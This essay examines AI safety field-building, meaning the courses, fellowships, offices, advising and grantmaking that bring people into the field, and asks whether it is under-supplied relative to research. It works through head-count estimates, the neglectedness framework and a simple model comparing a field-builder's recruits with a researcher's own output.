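# AI safety field-building: whether it is neglected relative to research, and who gets credit for it

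## What AI safety field-building is and who does it

AI safety is the effort to keep advanced artificial intelligence from causing a catastrophe, whether through misuse or because a system pursues ends that nobody intended. Direct work on AI safety is research, policy or engineering that addresses the risk itself, such as looking for signs of deception in a language model, drafting testing rules for AI companies, or stopping thieves from copying a model. Field-building supports the people who do direct work by finding more of them, training them, and giving them contacts, money, offices and organisations. A field-builder is someone who does this as their main job. *AI safety fieldbuilding*, an 80,000 Hours guide for people choosing a career, defines field-building as "developing talent and creating infrastructure for AI safety".

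Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), the field's largest funder, prefers the term "capacity-building". Its standing call for applications, *Funding for work that builds capacity to address risks from transformative AI*, applies the term to projects that help new people into the field, support those already there, or contribute to public discussion of AI and its effects. Including public discussion makes the term slightly broader than "field-building". A documentary that informs its viewers builds society's capacity in the funder's sense, but it builds the field only if some viewers end up working on AI safety or helping those who do. In practice the two terms overlap so much that the funder uses both. Its *Global Catastrophic Risks Opportunities* lists "field-building" among the purposes of a fund whose team includes the programme director for capacity-building.

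80,000 Hours estimates that a few dozen people worked full time on reducing risks from advanced AI in 2017, and that more than a thousand did by 2025. Some of them would have joined anyway as AI became news. The organisation's guide credits much of the growth to field-builders and argues that far too few people do this work, because someone who brings in several others may achieve more than they could alone (the multiplier argument). This claim needs checking, since 80,000 Hours is itself a field-building organisation and the guide is partly a recruiting document. Checking it means asking whether there are too few field-builders, and whether anyone can tell how much of a person's good work is owed to the field-builders who helped them. Without some answer about credit, it is hard to know what one more field-builder would be worth.

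### What field-builders run

Many people start with a course. BlueDot Impact's *Technical AI Safety* is free and takes thirty hours, spread over six days or six weeks. For each unit, participants read and write for two or three hours, then join about eight others on a video call with a facilitator who knows the subject. BlueDot's staff also look out for promising participants and introduce them to hiring managers and people who run fellowships. BlueDot offers grants of $20,000 to $200,000 to people who want to leave their jobs and move into the field.

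Fellowships take more time and usually provide a mentor. MATS (2026) ran its autumn research fellowship for ten weeks, mainly in Berkeley and London, with mentors from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and smaller research groups. Fellows received housing, meals, $5,000 a month for living expenses and $8,000 a month for computing. That round also added a track for founders and field-builders, a change for a programme that had developed around research. SPAR, the Supervised Program for Alignment Research, is part-time and remote, so it is easier to fit around a job or a degree. It pairs each newcomer with an experienced researcher for a three-month project, and it offered more than 130 projects in spring 2026.

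SPAR belongs to Kairos, a nonprofit that also supports student groups through its Pathfinder Fellowship. According to Kairos' *Start an AI safety group with the Pathfinder Fellowship*, organisers can claim expenses for anything "from compute to speaker events to pizza", and each is mentored by an experienced organiser. *Introducing the Pathfinder Fellowship* (Kairos, 2025) announced that Kairos was taking over the funding of student organisers from Open Philanthropy, which had paid them directly. The money still comes largely from Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, from which Kairos has since raised $50 million to cover two years (Kairos, 2026).

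Events are harder to classify. Golden Gate Institute's *The Curve* is an invitation-only conference that met in Berkeley on 2–4 October 2026. Its organisers bring together machine-learning researchers, politicians and union leaders, including both safety advocates and accelerationists, who want AI to advance faster. Attendees spend much of the weekend talking in small groups. Recruitment is not the conference's stated purpose, but 80,000 Hours counts it as field-building, reasoning that such events help people learn about AI safety, meet one another and start projects.

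Shared offices serve some of the same purposes all year round. Constellation, a research centre in Berkeley, houses organisations and individual researchers. It also runs an incubator for new organisations, a fellowship called Astra and, with Kairos, the three-month Generator Residency for people outside research. The London Initiative for Safe AI (LISA), another shared office, opened in September 2023. LASR Labs, a research programme based at LISA, lists Apollo Research, which tests AI models for dangerous behaviour, and ARENA, which trains research engineers, among its neighbours.

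80,000 Hours gives free career advice in one-on-one calls. It expects new advisers to hold ten to twelve calls a week with people who are often at a turning point (*Open position*, a 2026 job advertisement). An adviser may follow up a call by introducing the person to an expert or an employer. Other staff run a job board and headhunt for open posts. 80,000 Hours now also offers an AI adviser for people who would rather not apply for a call (*Get free, personalised advice on your highest-impact career*).

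The guide from 80,000 Hours also lists public writing and video, such as the video project AI in Context and *AI 2027*, a scenario of how AI might develop within a few years, because works like these are often someone's first encounter with the subject. Grantmakers pay for most of what the other field-builders do. Asya Bergal reports in *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* that her team at Coefficient Giving gave away more than $150 million in 2025. Its grantees over the years include nearly all the examples above, among them MATS, BlueDot, Constellation, 80,000 Hours, The Curve and many university groups.

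### How many hands touch one career

Marta, an invented example, writes payment software in Porto and has never met anyone who works on AI safety. She watches a video about AI risk, which a producer made with a funder's money, and signs up for BlueDot's course. One staff member wrote the curriculum, a facilitator leads her group, and another staff member, who scouts for talent, notices her and suggests research. She books a call with 80,000 Hours. The adviser thinks her experience would suit evaluations, which test what AI models can do and tend to do, and introduces her to a researcher who works on them. A grant assessor approves the money that lets her leave her job.

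An aspiring AI safety researcher might go to London for ARENA, a five-week machine learning course. A teacher helps her through the exercises, and LISA's office manager runs the rooms where she studies. She then joins SPAR, where a programme manager at Kairos sorts the applications and a researcher supervises her project for a few hours a week. The project helps her get into MATS. A programme manager there has picked the mentors, a mentor from an AI company guides her research, and a research manager meets her regularly to keep it moving. After the ten weeks, the mentor recommends her to a friend who is hiring, and she starts as a junior researcher.

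Fourteen people helped Marta into her AI safety job, not counting the funders and the friend who hired her. Three of them (the researcher she met through 80,000 Hours and her two mentors) do direct work for a living. Several of the fourteen could honestly say that she might not have got there without them. Her route is ordinary. *AI safety's biggest talent gap isn't researchers* (Kairos and Constellation, 2026) gives the usual path for a researcher as BlueDot, ARENA, SPAR, MATS and then a junior post.

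Real careers are less tidy, as in the cases Bergal collected from people whose work she rates highly. One of them, whom she calls Max, had believed since high school that human-level AI would arrive in his lifetime, but didn't know anyone was working on it. At college he learned practical machine learning through one acquaintance, and another put him in touch with the organisers of a small retreat. There, someone offered him a place as a teaching assistant at a machine-learning bootcamp run by Redwood Research, with three weeks to learn the material. He had expected to spend three days in the San Francisco Bay Area and stayed six weeks. He then interned at Redwood, where he got to know the person who later gave him a job. Somebody planned and paid for the retreat and the bootcamp, but not for the introductions along the way. Because Bergal chose her cases from among the successes, they can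 illustrate how people enter the field but not how often a retreat leads to a career in it.

### Field-builders, generalists and operations staff

"Generalist" is a broader term than "field-builder". Kairos and Constellation use it for programme managers, field-builders, chiefs of staff, founders and heads of organisations. These jobs are outside research but require a good knowledge of the field. The chief of staff at a company that evaluates AI models, for example, is a generalist but not a field-builder. She needs to understand the research and the people in it, but her work serves that company rather than the supply of people to the field. The first Generator Residency included both field-builders and other generalists. According to *What 27 AI safety generalists are building this summer*, some residents do field-building, such as running workshops for professionals who want to move into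 AI safety or compiling a directory of talent for several organisations to share. Others serve as chiefs of staff, or build tools for research on model welfare, the question of whether AI systems have interests that deserve moral weight.

Operations staff keep an organisation running. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* (2026), an overview of hiring in the field, mentions tasks such as handling contracts, internal guides and the shared mailbox, and paying salaries on time. People in the field divide this work into "hard" and "soft" operations. Hard operations covers areas such as finance, law and human resources, where professional expertise matters most and an experienced accountant can do the job well without any view on AI. Soft operations covers managing programmes and people, where decisions require an understanding of the field.

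MATS's *(Senior) Program Manager, Mentor Selection* (2026) is a good example of the soft kind. The manager will headhunt mentors, gather a committee's opinions on them, and propose how to divide fellows among mentors and lines of research. The advertisement compares the job to grantmaking, which makes sense because general management experience would not teach someone whose research deserves more fellows. The employer's size also matters. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* points out that almost every operations job in a small organisation needs some familiarity with AI safety, because the person who pays the invoices may also be planning the next workshop. A larger organisation can give those tasks to different people.

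The labels overlap. A programme manager at MATS is a field-builder, a generalist and a member of soft operations. An accountant there also works for a field-building organisation, but arguably fits none of the three labels. So when an employer complains that it cannot find operations staff, or a funder that there are too few generalists, they may or may not be talking about field-builders.

### Borderline cases

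Coefficient Giving says the line between capacity-building and direct work "can be fuzzy", so it sorts activities rather than people. Under its capacity-building programme, it is unlikely to give an academic lab general support for research, but it may pay for a training scheme or an event at the same lab.

Sorting people is harder because some researchers also mentor. According to SPAR, its mentors commit between two and ten hours a week and get help with their own projects in return. That is 5% to 25% of a forty-hour week, and those hours also produce research. If eight researchers each mentor for five hours a week, the field gains the equivalent of one full-time field-builder, but by job title all eight would be counted only as researchers. A professor who spends most of the week on research may also train dozens of students, though 80,000 Hours says that an academic with little interest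 in mentorship will not do much to develop talent.

Research managers at fellowships work closely on research, but they are still field-builders, because a fellowship exists to produce researchers and its papers are partly a means to that end. MATS's *Research Manager* (2026) describes someone who comments on drafts, makes sure each project has a workable plan, runs meetings and advises fellows on their careers. Some of the programme's research managers have become co-authors of the conference papers they supported. A manager who did the same things for the permanent safety team of an AI company would be closer to direct work, because that team's main purpose is research.

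Some policy papers and bills also draw people into the field. SB-1047, a 2024 California bill, would have placed safety duties on the developers of the largest AI models, but the governor vetoed it. Its drafters wanted a law, which makes their work direct. 80,000 Hours thinks the bill also set off a wide public debate and was probably many policymakers' first contact with the main topics of AI governance. *AI 2027* is a forecast, which is research, but the guide lists it as field-building because of its effect on readers. A count of field-builders should go by what people intended, so drafters and forecasters both belong with direct work. Credit has to depend on effects as well. If a lawyer reads SB-1047 and gives up her practice to work on AI policy, the bill's drafters get part of the credit for her new career, even though a census of field-builders would leave them out.

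## How many researchers and how many field-builders there are

Nobody has published a census of field-builders. The best substitute is Stephen McAleese's *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025), which counts about 1,100 full-time equivalents (FTEs) across the whole field in September 2025. One FTE is one person's full-time work, or the same hours shared among several people. McAleese was measuring how fast AI safety was growing, so his tables have no category for field-builders. The tables still include many of them, mostly under technical research, but their number has to be calculated.

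### What McAleese counted

McAleese looked for organisations using Google and Gemini Deep Research, an AI research tool, and Ryan Kidd of MATS shared data with him. For each organisation he checked the staff page, LinkedIn and published work, then made what he calls "an intuitive guess" at its number of full-time equivalents (FTEs). In the first version, the guesses totalled 1,109 FTEs, with 620 in technical AI safety and 489 in non-technical work such as policy, governance and advocacy. After readers sent corrections, he changed the figures to 604 and 500. The largest employer on his lists is the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, with 50 technical FTEs and 25 non-technical ones. The European AI Office has 50, and Anthropic, Google DeepMind and the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) have about 40 each.

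The field was much smaller a few years earlier. In 2022 McAleese estimated 300 technical and 100 non-technical FTEs. Hilton (2023), writing for 80,000 Hours in *How many people are working (directly) on reducing existential risk from AI?*, also estimated a total of 400, three quarters of them technical, with a 90% confidence interval of 200 to 1,000. McAleese gives no interval for 2025, though the estimate should surely have one because it is the sum of more than a hundred guesses.

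He also fitted curves to the numbers, which show technical FTEs growing by 21% a year and non-technical ones by about 30%. These growth rates are less reliable than the totals because McAleese gave every organisation its present size in every year since its founding. Google DeepMind, for example, has 30 safety researchers on the graph in 2010, the year it began. One reader who had been around in 2015 remembered at most 30 people doing such research worldwide, while the graph shows about 50, and McAleese agreed that 50 was too high. Inflated early years make a growth curve flatter, so the true technical growth rate is probably above 21%. His technical totals for 2022 and 2025 imply about 26% a year, although some of that increase comes from organisations he had overlooked the first time.

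### Field-builders inside the technical total

McAleese gives each technical organisation a research category, including five that exist largely to recruit, train or house other people. He lists MATS (20 FTEs), Constellation (18) and LISA (10) under miscellaneous technical research. PIBBSS, which runs a research fellowship, has 5 FTEs under "interdisciplinary", and Harvard's AI Safety Student Team has 5 under the safety of large language models. Together the five have 58 FTEs, about 5% of the field.

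Apart Research is harder to classify because it runs hackathons and a fellowship, which is field-building, but the participants also produce research. The first version of the table listed it twice, once with 10 FTEs and once with 40. Counting both rows as field-building would have given 108 FTEs out of 1,109, or 10%. When a reader asked whether one of the rows stood for hackathon volunteers, McAleese replied that it was a mistake, and the corrected table lists Apart once, with 30 FTEs. Counting it as field-building gives 88 FTEs out of 1,104, or 8%.

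The same sorting inflates the number of researchers. Miscellaneous technical research is the largest of McAleese's technical categories, and 78 of its 190 active FTEs are at MATS, Constellation, LISA and Apart. Excluding those four organizations, as well as PIBBSS and the Harvard group, reduces the number of technical FTEs from 604 to 516.

McAleese's list omits several well-known field-building organisations, including BlueDot, 80,000 Hours, Kairos and ARENA. BlueDot's team is seven people, according to 80,000 Hours, and Kairos had three employees until the spring of 2026. Adding those ten gives 98 field-builders out of 1,114, or 9%. The staff of 80,000 Hours and ARENA would raise the share further, as would student groups, of which McAleese lists only Harvard's. But for field-builders to make up a quarter of the field, he would have to have missed about 240 more of them and no researchers.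 That is about four times the combined staff of MATS, Constellation, LISA, PIBBSS and the Harvard group.

Some field-builders work at organisations that mainly do something else. GovAI runs fellowships alongside its governance research, and FAR.AI, a research nonprofit with 15 FTEs on the list, holds alignment workshops. The count of 98 excludes their staff but covers everyone at MATS, even the accountant. Counting hours instead of job titles would also include researchers who mentor. If each of SPAR's roughly 130 projects in spring 2026 had one mentor working two to ten hours a week, their mentoring was equivalent to the work of about 7 to 33 full-time people during that round.

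The definition of field-building affects the count more than any of these corrections. 80,000 Hours includes grantmaking and public communication. McAleese counts 15 FTEs at Open Philanthropy and 79 at nine advocacy organisations, which range from the protest group PauseAI to the AI Futures Project, the publisher of *AI 2027*. Reclassifying all 94 as field-builders raises the number of field-builders to 192, or 17% of the field. That is too high because, judged by their aims, most advocates do direct work. Many want to change a law or a company's conduct, whether or not anyone changes career as a result. Still, 17% is a reasonable upper bound for the organisations on the list.

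### Why other counts find thousands of researchers

In April 2026 Kairos and Constellation estimated that AI safety had a few thousand researchers and a few hundred people in non-research roles. They published no list of organisations behind these round figures, but they had two years' experience of running programmes and had talked to about thirty senior leaders in the field in the preceding six months. Their ratio of roughly ten to one is close to the one in McAleese's corrected tables, but their total is much higher. Even if "a few thousand" means only 2,000, that is nearly twice McAleese's figure for everyone in the field, technical or not. Seven months of growth at his rates would account for perhaps 150 of the additional people.

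Academics account for more of the gap. A researcher at the Center for Human-Compatible AI, a Berkeley group, objected in a comment to McAleese that his estimate counted only people at AI safety organisations. Many academics work on the same problems, some of them full time, without using the label or belonging to such an organisation. The commenter also said that several Chinese institutes were missing, and put the Berkeley group's technical staff at about 18 FTEs, where McAleese had 10. McAleese accepted the main point. He said his method would leave out, for example, someone who calls herself a language-model researcher and divides her time between new alignment methods and ordinary benchmarks. He also reports that the number of scholars who list AI governance as an interest on Google Scholar rose from 45 in 2022 to more than 300 in 2025, and not all of them can be working at the 49 organisations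 on his non-technical list.

Some entries, by contrast, are too high. A member of the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence in Cambridge pointed out that its 25 FTEs work on a broad range of topics in the ethics and governance of AI, and that maybe a quarter of this work concerns the most advanced systems, which would leave about six FTEs. McAleese replied that he had guessed the relevant fraction at each non-technical organisation and might have guessed too high in some cases.

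Estimates also differ for the companies that build the largest models. McAleese's published tables list 105 safety FTEs at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, 85 technical and 20 in governance. He included only teams that work full time on technical safety or interpretability, and he concedes that a large number of staff who do such work occasionally might add up to a good deal. One reader thought Google DeepMind's technical safety team had more than 40 people, not 30. In a newer Bloomberg column, *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, Olson (2026) wrote that the people working to make AI safe "might fit on a single transatlantic flight". According to *Safety's rounding error*, Mentat's digest of the column, this meant about 373 full-time staff at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, or 3.4% of a workforce of more than 11,000.

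That is three and a half times McAleese's figure. OpenAI contributes to the difference, with roughly 200 safety staff in Mentat's count and 25 in McAleese's. xAI adds little, since its safety team reportedly had two or three members. OpenAI is unlikely to have hired 175 safety staff in the six months between the two counts, so the counts probably include different jobs. Mentat notes that Olson's column doesn't define "safety", which could cover alignment research, attempts to break a model's safeguards, the policing of abusive users and policy work. McAleese would not count someone who removes scam accounts, for example.

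Another reader of McAleese's analysis tried to estimate the undercount from McAleese's own revisions. In 2022 McAleese thought that fewer than 50 technical researchers had been active in 2016, but by 2025 he put the number above 100. The reader argued that if McAleese keeps discovering people who had been working in the field for years, he is probably missing many now, and the true number today may be 50% to 100% higher than his estimate. Applied to the whole field, this would mean between 1,650 and 2,200 FTEs, which is close to "a few thousand". But part of the increase in the 2016 figure came from a change in method. McAleese explained that in 2022 he had assumed that organisations start with one person and grow steadily, whereas in 2025 he gave them their full present size from the beginning. That change would raise the 2016 figure even if he had discovered nobody new.

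Other recent estimates also support the larger total. 80,000 Hours' *How AI could create the world’s biggest problems* puts the number of people focused on the most important challenges from AI at only a few thousand, though these challenges include dangers such as a small group using AI to seize power. Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, is "pretty confident it's thousands rather than tens of thousands" for misalignment, the risk that AI systems pursue goals nobody intended. He bases this on his knowledge of the organisations in the field. 80,000 Hours has commissioned more careful estimates from a forecaster, which Todd says are still unpublished.

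The true number of researchers is probably well above 516. The people McAleese missed at universities and AI companies are nearly all researchers, so counting them would make field-builders a smaller share of the field. Adding the organisations missing from his list would have the opposite effect.

### Non-research is not the same as field-building

Kairos and Constellation classify people by role, while McAleese mostly classifies organisations by subject, so the two methods can count the same person differently. McAleese would count a policy researcher at GovAI as non-technical, but Kairos and Constellation would count her as a researcher. McAleese would count both the chief of staff at METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and a programme manager at MATS as technical because their organisations are, but Kairos and Constellation would count both as non-research. Of these two, only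 the programme manager is a field-builder.

Field-builders are only some of the "few hundred" people in non-research roles. McAleese's corrected and extended list includes 98 field-builders, which is consistent with this. If field-builders are a third of the people in non-research roles, then ten researchers per non-researcher means thirty researchers per field-builder.

### How many people enter each year

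All these figures are for people working at a given time, but arguments about neglect often rely on the number who enter in a year. Kairos and Constellation expected about 20 research fellowships to train between 2,000 and 2,500 fellows in 2026, and seven other programmes to train about 300. They projected the larger number from public and private information, partly by extending trends in data that ended in late 2024. 80,000 Hours repeats the comparison, using figures of around 2,000 and 300, as evidence that field-building is neglected.

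Most of the 300, however, are not training to be field-builders. The seven programmes are:

- the Tarbell Fellowship, for journalists who cover AI
- Catalyze Impact and Seldon Lab, for founders of new organisations and companies
- the Horizon Fellowship, for people going into US policy, and the Talos Fellowship, for EU policy
- the Frame Fellowship, for people who communicate about AI to the public
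- Kairos's Pathfinder Fellowship, for organisers of university groups

Someone who goes from Horizon to an office in Congress works directly on policy. A founder may start a fellowship or a security company. Only Pathfinder is clearly about field-building, and Kairos and Constellation say that the vast majority of Pathfinder fellows still intend to become researchers. The research side is also mixed, since it includes policy fellowships at GovAI and the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS).

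Counting fellows also exaggerates the number of people, because someone who does a project with SPAR in spring and goes on to MATS in autumn is counted twice. If every research fellow attended two programmes in the year, 2,000 to 2,500 fellows would be 1,000 to 1,250 people. Fellowships also last only weeks or months, so it would be a mistake to add 2,000 fellows to the stock of researchers as 2,000 people. Even if all 2,000 worked full time for ten weeks, as MATS fellows do, they would do about 385 person-years of work, and SPAR's fellows are part-time.

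The number of researchers has grown much more slowly than that. McAleese's totals rose from 400 in 2022 to 1,104 in 2025, or about 235 FTEs a year. For each FTE added per year, there are between eight and eleven research fellowship places in 2026. Repeat attendance must explain some of the difference, and some fellows take jobs at universities or companies that he undercounts. Others already had a job in the field, or never get one. Whatever the mix, the number of fellows is a poor guide to how many researchers the field gains.

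Apart from Pathfinder, the only dedicated training for field-builders that Kairos and Constellation found in April 2026 was a handful of places on Constellation's Astra fellowship. They estimated that the two programmes together lead to five to ten generalists a year being hired for field-building. That would add 5% to 10% a year to the 98 field-builders counted above, before anyone leaves, while technical research has been growing by 21% or more. The 5% to 10% is a minimum, because a student group organiser may go straight to a field-building job and a researcher may start her own programme.

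The Generator Residency has already changed this flow. Kairos and Constellation planned its first round, which ran from June to August 2026, for 15 to 30 generalists, and aimed to find jobs within a year for most of those who wanted one. If only a third of the residents became field-builders, that would be another five to ten people, enough to double the number from dedicated routes. Residents have also started programmes, including two listed in *AI Research & AI Safety Programs Map* (Larkin, 2026): M3, a paid fellowship for senior security professionals, and the Longitude DC Intensive, for technical people moving into policy. The founders of these programmes are field-builders, but most of the graduates will go into direct work, which is one reason a flow of trainees will always look lopsided.

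### The ratio under each definition

In the table, "field-building organisations" means MATS, Constellation, LISA, PIBBSS, the Harvard group, Apart, BlueDot and Kairos, unless otherwise noted. The figures from McAleese's list are full-time equivalents (FTEs).

| Who is compared | Research or direct work | Field-building or non-research | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone else on McAleese's list against field-building organisations, without Apart, BlueDot and Kairos | 1,046 | 58 | 18 to 1 |
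| Everyone else on the list against field-building organisations | 1,016 | 98 | 10 to 1 |
| The same, with Olson's number for safety staff at AI companies | about 1,280 | 98 | 13 to 1 |
| Technical researchers against field-building organisations | 516 | 98 | 5 to 1 |
| Everyone else on the list against field-building organisations, grantmakers and advocates | 922 | 192 | 5 to 1 |
| Technical researchers against field-building organisations, grantmakers and advocates | 516 | 192 | 3 to 1 |
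| Researchers against people in non-research roles (Kairos and Constellation) | a few thousand | a few hundred | about 10 to 1 |
| Research fellows against non-research fellows, 2026 | 2,000–2,500 | about 300 | 7 or 8 to 1 |
| Research fellows against field-building generalists hired in a year | 2,000–2,500 | 5–10 | 200 to 500 to 1 |

The last row has the highest ratio but is the least useful, because it compares people in training with people in jobs. If only one research fellow in ten found work in the field, the like-for-like ratio would be between 20 and 50 to 1. The lowest ratio, 3 to 1, leaves all policy work out of the research count and treats every advocate as a field-builder.

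Researchers outnumber field-builders by at least three to one under every definition in the table, and by ten to one or more under the definitions closest to ordinary usage. Because the ratio depends on the definition, anyone who quotes one should say who was counted.

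## What would make field-building under-supplied

A ratio of ten researchers to every field-builder doesn't by itself show whether there are too few field-builders, too many or the right number. A school with sixty teachers and one head is not short of heads, because most of its work is teaching and a second head would add little. To turn the ratio into career advice, someone has to estimate what the next field-builder would achieve, and what the same person would otherwise have achieved in research.

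### From neglected to under-supplied

The worry about neglect comes from effective altruism, a movement of people who try to do as much good as they can with their time and money. Effective altruists often compare problems on three factors, which 80,000 Hours' *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact* calls scale, solvability and neglectedness. Scale is how much good solving the whole problem would do. Solvability, also known as tractability, is the share of the problem that doubling the resources would solve. Neglectedness depends on how many people or dollars the problem already gets. *ITN framework*, an entry in the Effective Altruism Forum's wiki, traces the method to Holden Karnofsky, who developed it around 2013 at what later became Open Philanthropy.

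In 2014 Owen Cotton-Barratt wrote the factors as fractions, so that multiplying them gives the good that one more person does:

(good done ÷ % of problem solved) × (% of problem solved ÷ % increase in resources) × (% increase in resources ÷ extra person) = good done ÷ extra person

The third fraction is neglectedness. One newcomer enlarges a field of 100 people by 1% and a field of 1,000 by 0.1%, so if the other two fractions are equal, joining the smaller field does ten times as much good. This reasoning relies on diminishing returns, which arise because people take the best opportunities first.

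Nobody has shown that the other fractions are equal for field-building and research. The extended version of McAleese's list has 98 field-builders and about 1,000 other people. Suppose that returns are logarithmic, so each doubling of a group adds the same amount of good, and that doubling the larger group would do ten times as much good as doubling the smaller one. Then one more person does about the same good in either group, and ten to one is the right ratio. If doubling the larger group were only three times as good, an extra field-builder would do about three times as much good as an extra researcher, and if it were thirty times as good, about a third as much.

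Field-building can be neglected, meaning that few people do it, without being under-supplied. It is under-supplied only if one more person would do more good there than in whatever they would do instead. 80,000 Hours warns that neglectedness is a good guide only when other people have bad reasons for staying away. Schools, for example, have a good reason to employ few head teachers. A bad reason in AI safety would be that people choose research for its prestige when they could do more good in field-building.

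Almost anything can look neglected if it is defined narrowly enough. As 80,000 Hours points out, malaria will seem more pressing than global health as a whole, because it is a particularly promising part of global health. Field-building is likewise a part of AI safety, not a separate problem. The field presumably has even fewer lawyers than field-builders, but that alone is not a reason for researchers to retrain in law.

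It is also easy to count the same fact several times. Robert Wiblin (2016), in *The Important/Neglected/Tractable framework needs to be applied with care*, describes how a cause can score well on all three factors because few people work on it, which leaves the problem serious and the most promising approaches untried. An advocate of field-building could count the figure of 98 several times in this way. *Against neglectedness* (2017) goes further and argues that even a shallow look at what people could do in an area is better evidence than the number of people already there, because that number alone does not show how fast returns fall.

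Returns to field-building may not fall as more people join. 80,000 Hours' current career guide, *How to make a difference*, notes that returns can rise while fewer than a hundred people work on an issue, and the 98 field-builders are just under that number. For example, Talent Commons, a database of candidates that Kairos is piloting with other programmes, should become more useful with each programme that joins. If much of field-building is like this, the next field-builder could be worth more than the last, but not for the usual reason given for working on neglected issues, which assumes that returns fall.

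A programme's average results can also mislead about what additional staff would achieve. Imagine a fellowship whose four staff bring twenty people a year into the field who would not otherwise have come, an average of five per employee. A fifth employee might add one more person if the programme has already signed up every good mentor, or ten if she can open a second site. Most evidence that field-building works is of this average kind, since it comes from what past programmes achieved.

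In her March 2026 essay, Asya Bergal says she thinks many of the marginal hires at organisations such as METR, GovAI and the UK's AI Security Institute could found or help lead a capacity-building organisation, and would have more impact if they did. She acknowledges that she has no rigorous method for comparing the two kinds of work. In 2021, when she divided her week between technical and capacity-building grants, she thought the capacity-building team had several times the impact, maybe ten times, but she now finds the opportunities in technical grantmaking significantly better than they were then.

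### The multiplier argument

Bergal begins with a deliberately naive version of the argument for field-building. Instead of spending a little time on direct work, you could spend it persuading an equally talented friend to do direct work for the rest of her life. That would nearly double what you achieve over your career, because you would still have almost all of your own working life left. The argument assumes that people can be persuaded, that they are about as able as the person who persuades them, that they would not have joined anyway, and that the work they join does good.

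Bergal is most useful on persuasion. Her team's 2023 survey suggests that careers can be steered. The team asked 329 people who worked on global catastrophic risks, or seemed likely to, for the four biggest influences on their careers. Without being prompted with a list, 60% named a programme or organisation that the team funded. However, the team found some respondents through field-building organisations, and respondents knew which funder was asking. Because the survey covered only people already in the field or likely to enter it, it also cannot show how many others heard the same pitch and did not change careers.

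As for ability, a researcher who recruits someone half as productive as themselves adds the equivalent of half their own output to the field. The recruiter's own talents matter too, since a good researcher may be a poor organiser. When Bergal put her claim about marginal hires to Buck Shlegeris, who runs the research organisation Redwood Research, he said he didn't know how many of them could do the job, but that those who could should strongly consider it.

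The third premise is harder to check, and the accounts of two of Bergal's own colleagues count somewhat against it. Julian Hazell says a career grant and a GovAI fellowship made him useful much faster, but thinks he would probably have gone into AI governance anyway. Catherine Brewer guesses that friends in Oxford who were already thinking about AI safety led her to take it seriously about six months earlier than she otherwise would have. Gaining six months of a good person's work is worthwhile, but it is much less than gaining a whole career.

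The last premise matters less to the choice between research and field-building than it first appears. One commenter on Bergal's essay thinks most current alignment work is useless, like most work in any field. If all of it were useless, field-building would achieve nothing, but a person who left research to do it would give up nothing either. The premise becomes decisive if some of the work does harm, because a field-builder multiplies that harm too.

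### A worked model

In a simple model, a researcher produces one unit of useful work a year for the T years in which such work still matters, for a total of T. A field-builder produces nothing directly, but each year she reaches n people and raises each one's chance of entering the field by p, the uplift. Her recruits are each q times as productive as the researcher and take d years to start contributing.

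On average, each year of field-building adds npq to the yearly output of the field. Recruits from the first day work for T − d years, while people she reaches in the last d years contribute nothing in time. The combined output of her recruits therefore starts at zero after d years and climbs in a straight line to npq(T − d). Her total is the area of the triangle under that line:

npq(T − d)² ÷ 2

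Suppose a field-builder reaches ten people a year. Her recruits take nine months to start contributing and are then 80% as productive as a researcher, and the work matters for five years. If she raises each person's chance of joining the field by 10 percentage points, she adds one extra recruit a year, and together her recruits produce 7.2 researcher-years of work, compared with the researcher's 5. She breaks even at about 7 points. If the work matters for only two years, she needs about 32 points, or roughly three extra recruits from every ten people she reaches.

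The table shows the uplift at which she matches the researcher, in percentage points, with n and q unchanged.

| Years in which the work still matters | Recruits need 5 months | Recruits need 9 months | Recruits need 2 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 20 | 32 | impossible |
| 3 | 11 | 15 | 75 |
| 5 | 6 | 7 | 14 |
| 10 | 3 | 3 | 4 |

Time matters so much because recruits accumulate. In the five-year example, half of the field-builder's total arrives in the last fifteen months, while the researcher has produced half of hers by the middle of the third year.

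Ten people a year may be too low an estimate. Kairos expected to hold six workshops of about thirty people each between June and November 2026. If five staff did nothing else in that time, each would account for 36 participants. Even if Kairos ran no other workshops that year, an uplift of 2 points would then be enough over five years.

The model omits the benefit of getting people into the field sooner. Someone recruited on the first day adds 3.4 units over five years, and someone who would have come anyway but starts six months sooner adds 0.4, so eight or nine of the second kind equal one of the first. The model also doesn't count the people brought in by earlier recruits or attracted by researchers' papers. It values whatever the recruits gave up at zero. One of Bergal's commenters objected to this, asking why someone with a decade's experience of feeding the homeless should switch to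 AI safety.

Another simplification is that every recruit finds a mentor and a job, and that none of them does harm.

### Short timelines and automated research

If AI systems will soon do most research themselves, T is small, and training people looks like a slow way to help. With an uplift of 10 points and a delay of two years, the field-builder overtakes the researcher only if the work matters for at least about 5.8 years. This threshold falls to 3.9 years with a delay of nine months, and to 3.3 years with a delay of five months.

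Kairos once considered redirecting much of its work because of this objection. It had estimated that its most promising participants would take one to three years to have an impact. It now estimates five to nine months, mainly because people feel more urgency. Some drop out of university to do direct work, and others leave well-paid jobs to train. Bergal has also seen many people, including some university students, start useful work within a year, and thinks short timelines count mainly against programmes for high-school students.

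These shorter delays make a big difference in the model, but Kairos's estimate covers only roughly the best tenth of SPAR participants and the best 30% of student organisers in Pathfinder. Kairos gave it while announcing new funding and jobs, and didn't include the data behind it. If two of the ten people a field-builder reaches are this quick and the rest take two years, the nine-month column overstates her contribution. The slower eight contribute nothing within a two-year horizon, and the quick two would need an uplift above 100 points to make up for them. Field-building could then beat research only if she selected much more strictly and still reached many people.

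Automation might also make recruits less valuable before T runs out. One of Bergal's commenters, who expects AI to surpass top experts in 2028, guessed that half of the people who begin studying AI safety in the next year will never catch up with the research ability of frontier models. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) measures the progress of the company's own agents. Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026) reports that these agents completed 46% of two- to four-hour research tasks without human help. They managed 79% of checks on training runs, but failed three quarters of the complex coding tasks involved in running models for users. OpenAI still describes humans as central to AI development.

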